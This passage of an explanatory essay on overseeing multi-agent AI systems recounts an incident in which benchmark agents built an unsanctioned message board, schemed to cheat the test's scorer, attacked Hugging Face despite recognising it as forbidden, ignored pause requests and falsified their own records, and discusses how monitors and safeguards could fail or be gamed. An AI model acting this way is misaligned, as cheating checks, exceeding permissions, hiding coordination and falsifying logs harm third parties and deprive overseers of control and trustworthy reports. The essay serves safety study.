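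*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

*p* is the share of invoices that each reviewer misses, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. If *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 5.5%, or 55 of 1,000 invoices.

Copies of one base model share its weaknesses, so their mistakes are likely to be strongly correlated, and adding copies may hardly help. Suppose the model never detects 50 of the 1,000 faults, perhaps because it lacks information about a particular tax rule, and each copy misses another 50 at random. One copy misses 100 faults, two copies together miss about 53, and ten copies still miss 50. Ten reviewers who each missed 100 faults independently would almost certainly catch every fault between them.

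A second check is more useful if its weaknesses differ from the first's. An ordinary program that adds up the figures can't judge whether an invoice looks suspicious, but it will never make a language model's arithmetic mistakes. Two such checks can do better than two that fail independently, because each can be strong where the other is weak.

Copies may also share bad habits. If training has taught a model to help other agents even when it shouldn't, every copy used as a reviewer will have the same tendency. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that hundreds of its agents had behaved roughly this way.

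### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software through a specified flaw. Each was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and worked at OpenAI for six days.

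Many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. One agent with such a task began leaving messages in an internal system that other agents could reach. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined, and eventually about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They mostly discussed how to cheat the program that scored the test. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

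The effort did not help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answer they needed but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check.

#### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a lot of time. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test. A lone agent might learn something useful this way but couldn't use it, whereas the group could pass the result on to hundreds of others.

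One agent also became an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this agent. Coordination was far from perfect, and some agents ignored requests to pause and disrupted one another's work.

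Being in a group also seems to have weakened the agents' restraint. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to attack another company's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

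#### What the shared model added

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The 700 attackers therefore did not reach agreement independently.

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to how it trained the internal model. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training had rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. OpenAI believes these grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked as a team. The model also rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

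Some of the bad behaviour didn't require a group, since agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another. The incident can't show how much the group added, because nobody repeated the test with agents that really were isolated, or with agents built on many different models. Most likely, the tendency to cheat came from the model the agents shared, and the group made the cheating much more effective.

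#### Drexler's features in practice

Each agent had several of the features that Drexler recommends, including a specific task, limited access and no permitted contact with the others. But a task ends only if the agent can finish it or give up, and these agents did neither. The limits on access failed because the designers had overlooked a connection. The incident provides less evidence about separate checks, because OpenAI had not set the agents up to check one another.

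OpenAI also ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on those products would have detected the incident. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, and OpenAI didn't run the test with those safeguards at the time.

People were slow to notice the group. Agents left the first message on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of the activity later that month. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages. Their repairs accidentally erased the board where agents left them, but the agents soon built another after OpenAI resumed its tests. According to the summary of OpenAI's report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on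 them. The attack peaked on 11 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, the shared model made one part of the response simpler. OpenAI ended the test runs and locked away the internal model's weights, which removed the source of about 95% of the agents. If the agents had come from fifty developers, somebody would have had to find and withdraw fifty models.

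Tracing was possible but laborious. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading one item a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 29 weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also couldn't rule out that it had misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

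Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own records, about 7% of the total. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious tests, apparently aimed at the scoring program rather than at people, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Readable messages help with control only if people can trust the record and have time to read it.

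### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful about groups. They argue that a system of many agents could be easier to govern than one AGI, because people would regulate visible transactions rather than try to align an opaque mind. They propose a controlled market in which agents trade services, with four layers of safeguards:

1. *Market design* sets the rules. Agents work in a closed environment whose connections to the outside world people monitor. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and a permanent log records what it does. An agent may have to leave a deposit before it takes on a risky job, and it loses the deposit if it causes harm. Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or halt trading when activity rises suddenly.
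2. *Agent safety* sets a minimum standard for every participant. An agent must resist manipulation, for example, and authorised people must be able to stop it, along with any work it has handed to others.
3. *Monitoring* looks for dangers that the rules didn't anticipate. Independent overseers watch how agents interact, testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and investigators have tools for reconstructing an incident.
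4. *Regulation* comes from outside the market. It covers legal liability, insurance, technical standards, limits on how much power any group of agents can gather, and agreements between countries.

If each of the four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous events, only one dangerous event in 10,000 would get past all of them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. But they also expect AI systems to judge whether agents have done their jobs, help monitor the market and search for weaknesses. If those systems all used the same base model as the agents, one blind spot could weaken three of the four layers. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges, but this would help only if those bodies didn't all use the same model.

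Another difficulty is that a circuit breaker works only on a channel that somebody is measuring. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. Such a rise should trigger a circuit breaker, but OpenAI didn't know that the channel was in use.

#### Recognising a patchwork AGI

If general capability first appears in a network of agents, people may not notice. Tomašev and colleagues would look for stable clusters of agents and for problems that only groups can solve. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. A sudden jump in ability would be especially worrying if the same agents were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

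Tomašev and colleagues expect that the change may be gradual, in which case no single threshold would mark it and overseers would have to follow trends. Methods for finding influential groups of people in social networks would also need adapting, because agents, unlike people, can copy themselves and create temporary assistants. Agents that know the thresholds may stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the measures secret.

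#### What remains untested

Tomašev and colleagues admit that many of these safeguards don't yet exist in a working form, and they report no experiments. Several also have drawbacks that only a trial could measure. A market with no outside connections would be safest, but it would be of little use to someone who wants an agent to book a flight. Requiring human approval for important actions protects people only while they can keep up with the requests, and a capable group of agents could send more than they can review.

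Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so competitors that skip them may take their customers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. This would work if failures harmed the buyer, but a buyer may not care about harm to others. Tomašev and colleagues also propose taxing such harm, and give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text, making it worse for everyone. A program can measure repetition and set a fee, but it would be far harder to set the right fee for a small increase in the chance of a disaster.

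### Designed teams and open networks

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about networks that form without a plan, since people who deliberately build a system from many agents can include safeguards from the start. The difference between the two affects all four tests of control:

| Test | Designed team | Open network |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The owner can test the whole team before using it | Members and connections change after any test |
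| Inspect | The owner can keep every message | Each owner sees only part of the exchange |
| Correct or stop | The owner can replace an agent or switch everything off | Stopping one agent may leave work it passed on still running |
| Trace | One set of records covers the job | Investigators need records from many owners |

The company with four payment services has a designed team. If it pays the wrong supplier, an accountant can follow the form from one service to the next, and the company is clearly responsible. If the company's agent instead hires another firm's agent to check invoices, and that agent hires a third to read handwriting, the company may not know that the third agent exists. If the payment then goes wrong, each owner can truthfully say that its agent did only a small part of the job.

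Corporate law solves a similar problem by holding a firm liable for what its employees do together. Tomašev and colleagues think the law could treat a group of agents the same way. This is simplest when the group has stable membership and some money to pay damages. For looser networks, they rely on the link between each agent and a legal owner, which would at least give investigators someone to question.

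Open networks would also need a shared institution to register identities, keep the logs and halt trading. Whoever controlled that institution could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others, so Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture it. Dividing control among several institutions reduces this danger but makes it harder to halt trading quickly.

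The agents in the Hugging Face incident fall between the two columns of the table. OpenAI owned them and the computers they ran on, but nobody designed the network they formed. Although ownership didn't enable OpenAI to predict the network or notice it in time, it did let the company shut the agents down, withdraw their model and give outside investigators most of the records. In an open network with twenty owners, all twenty would have had to agree to take those steps.
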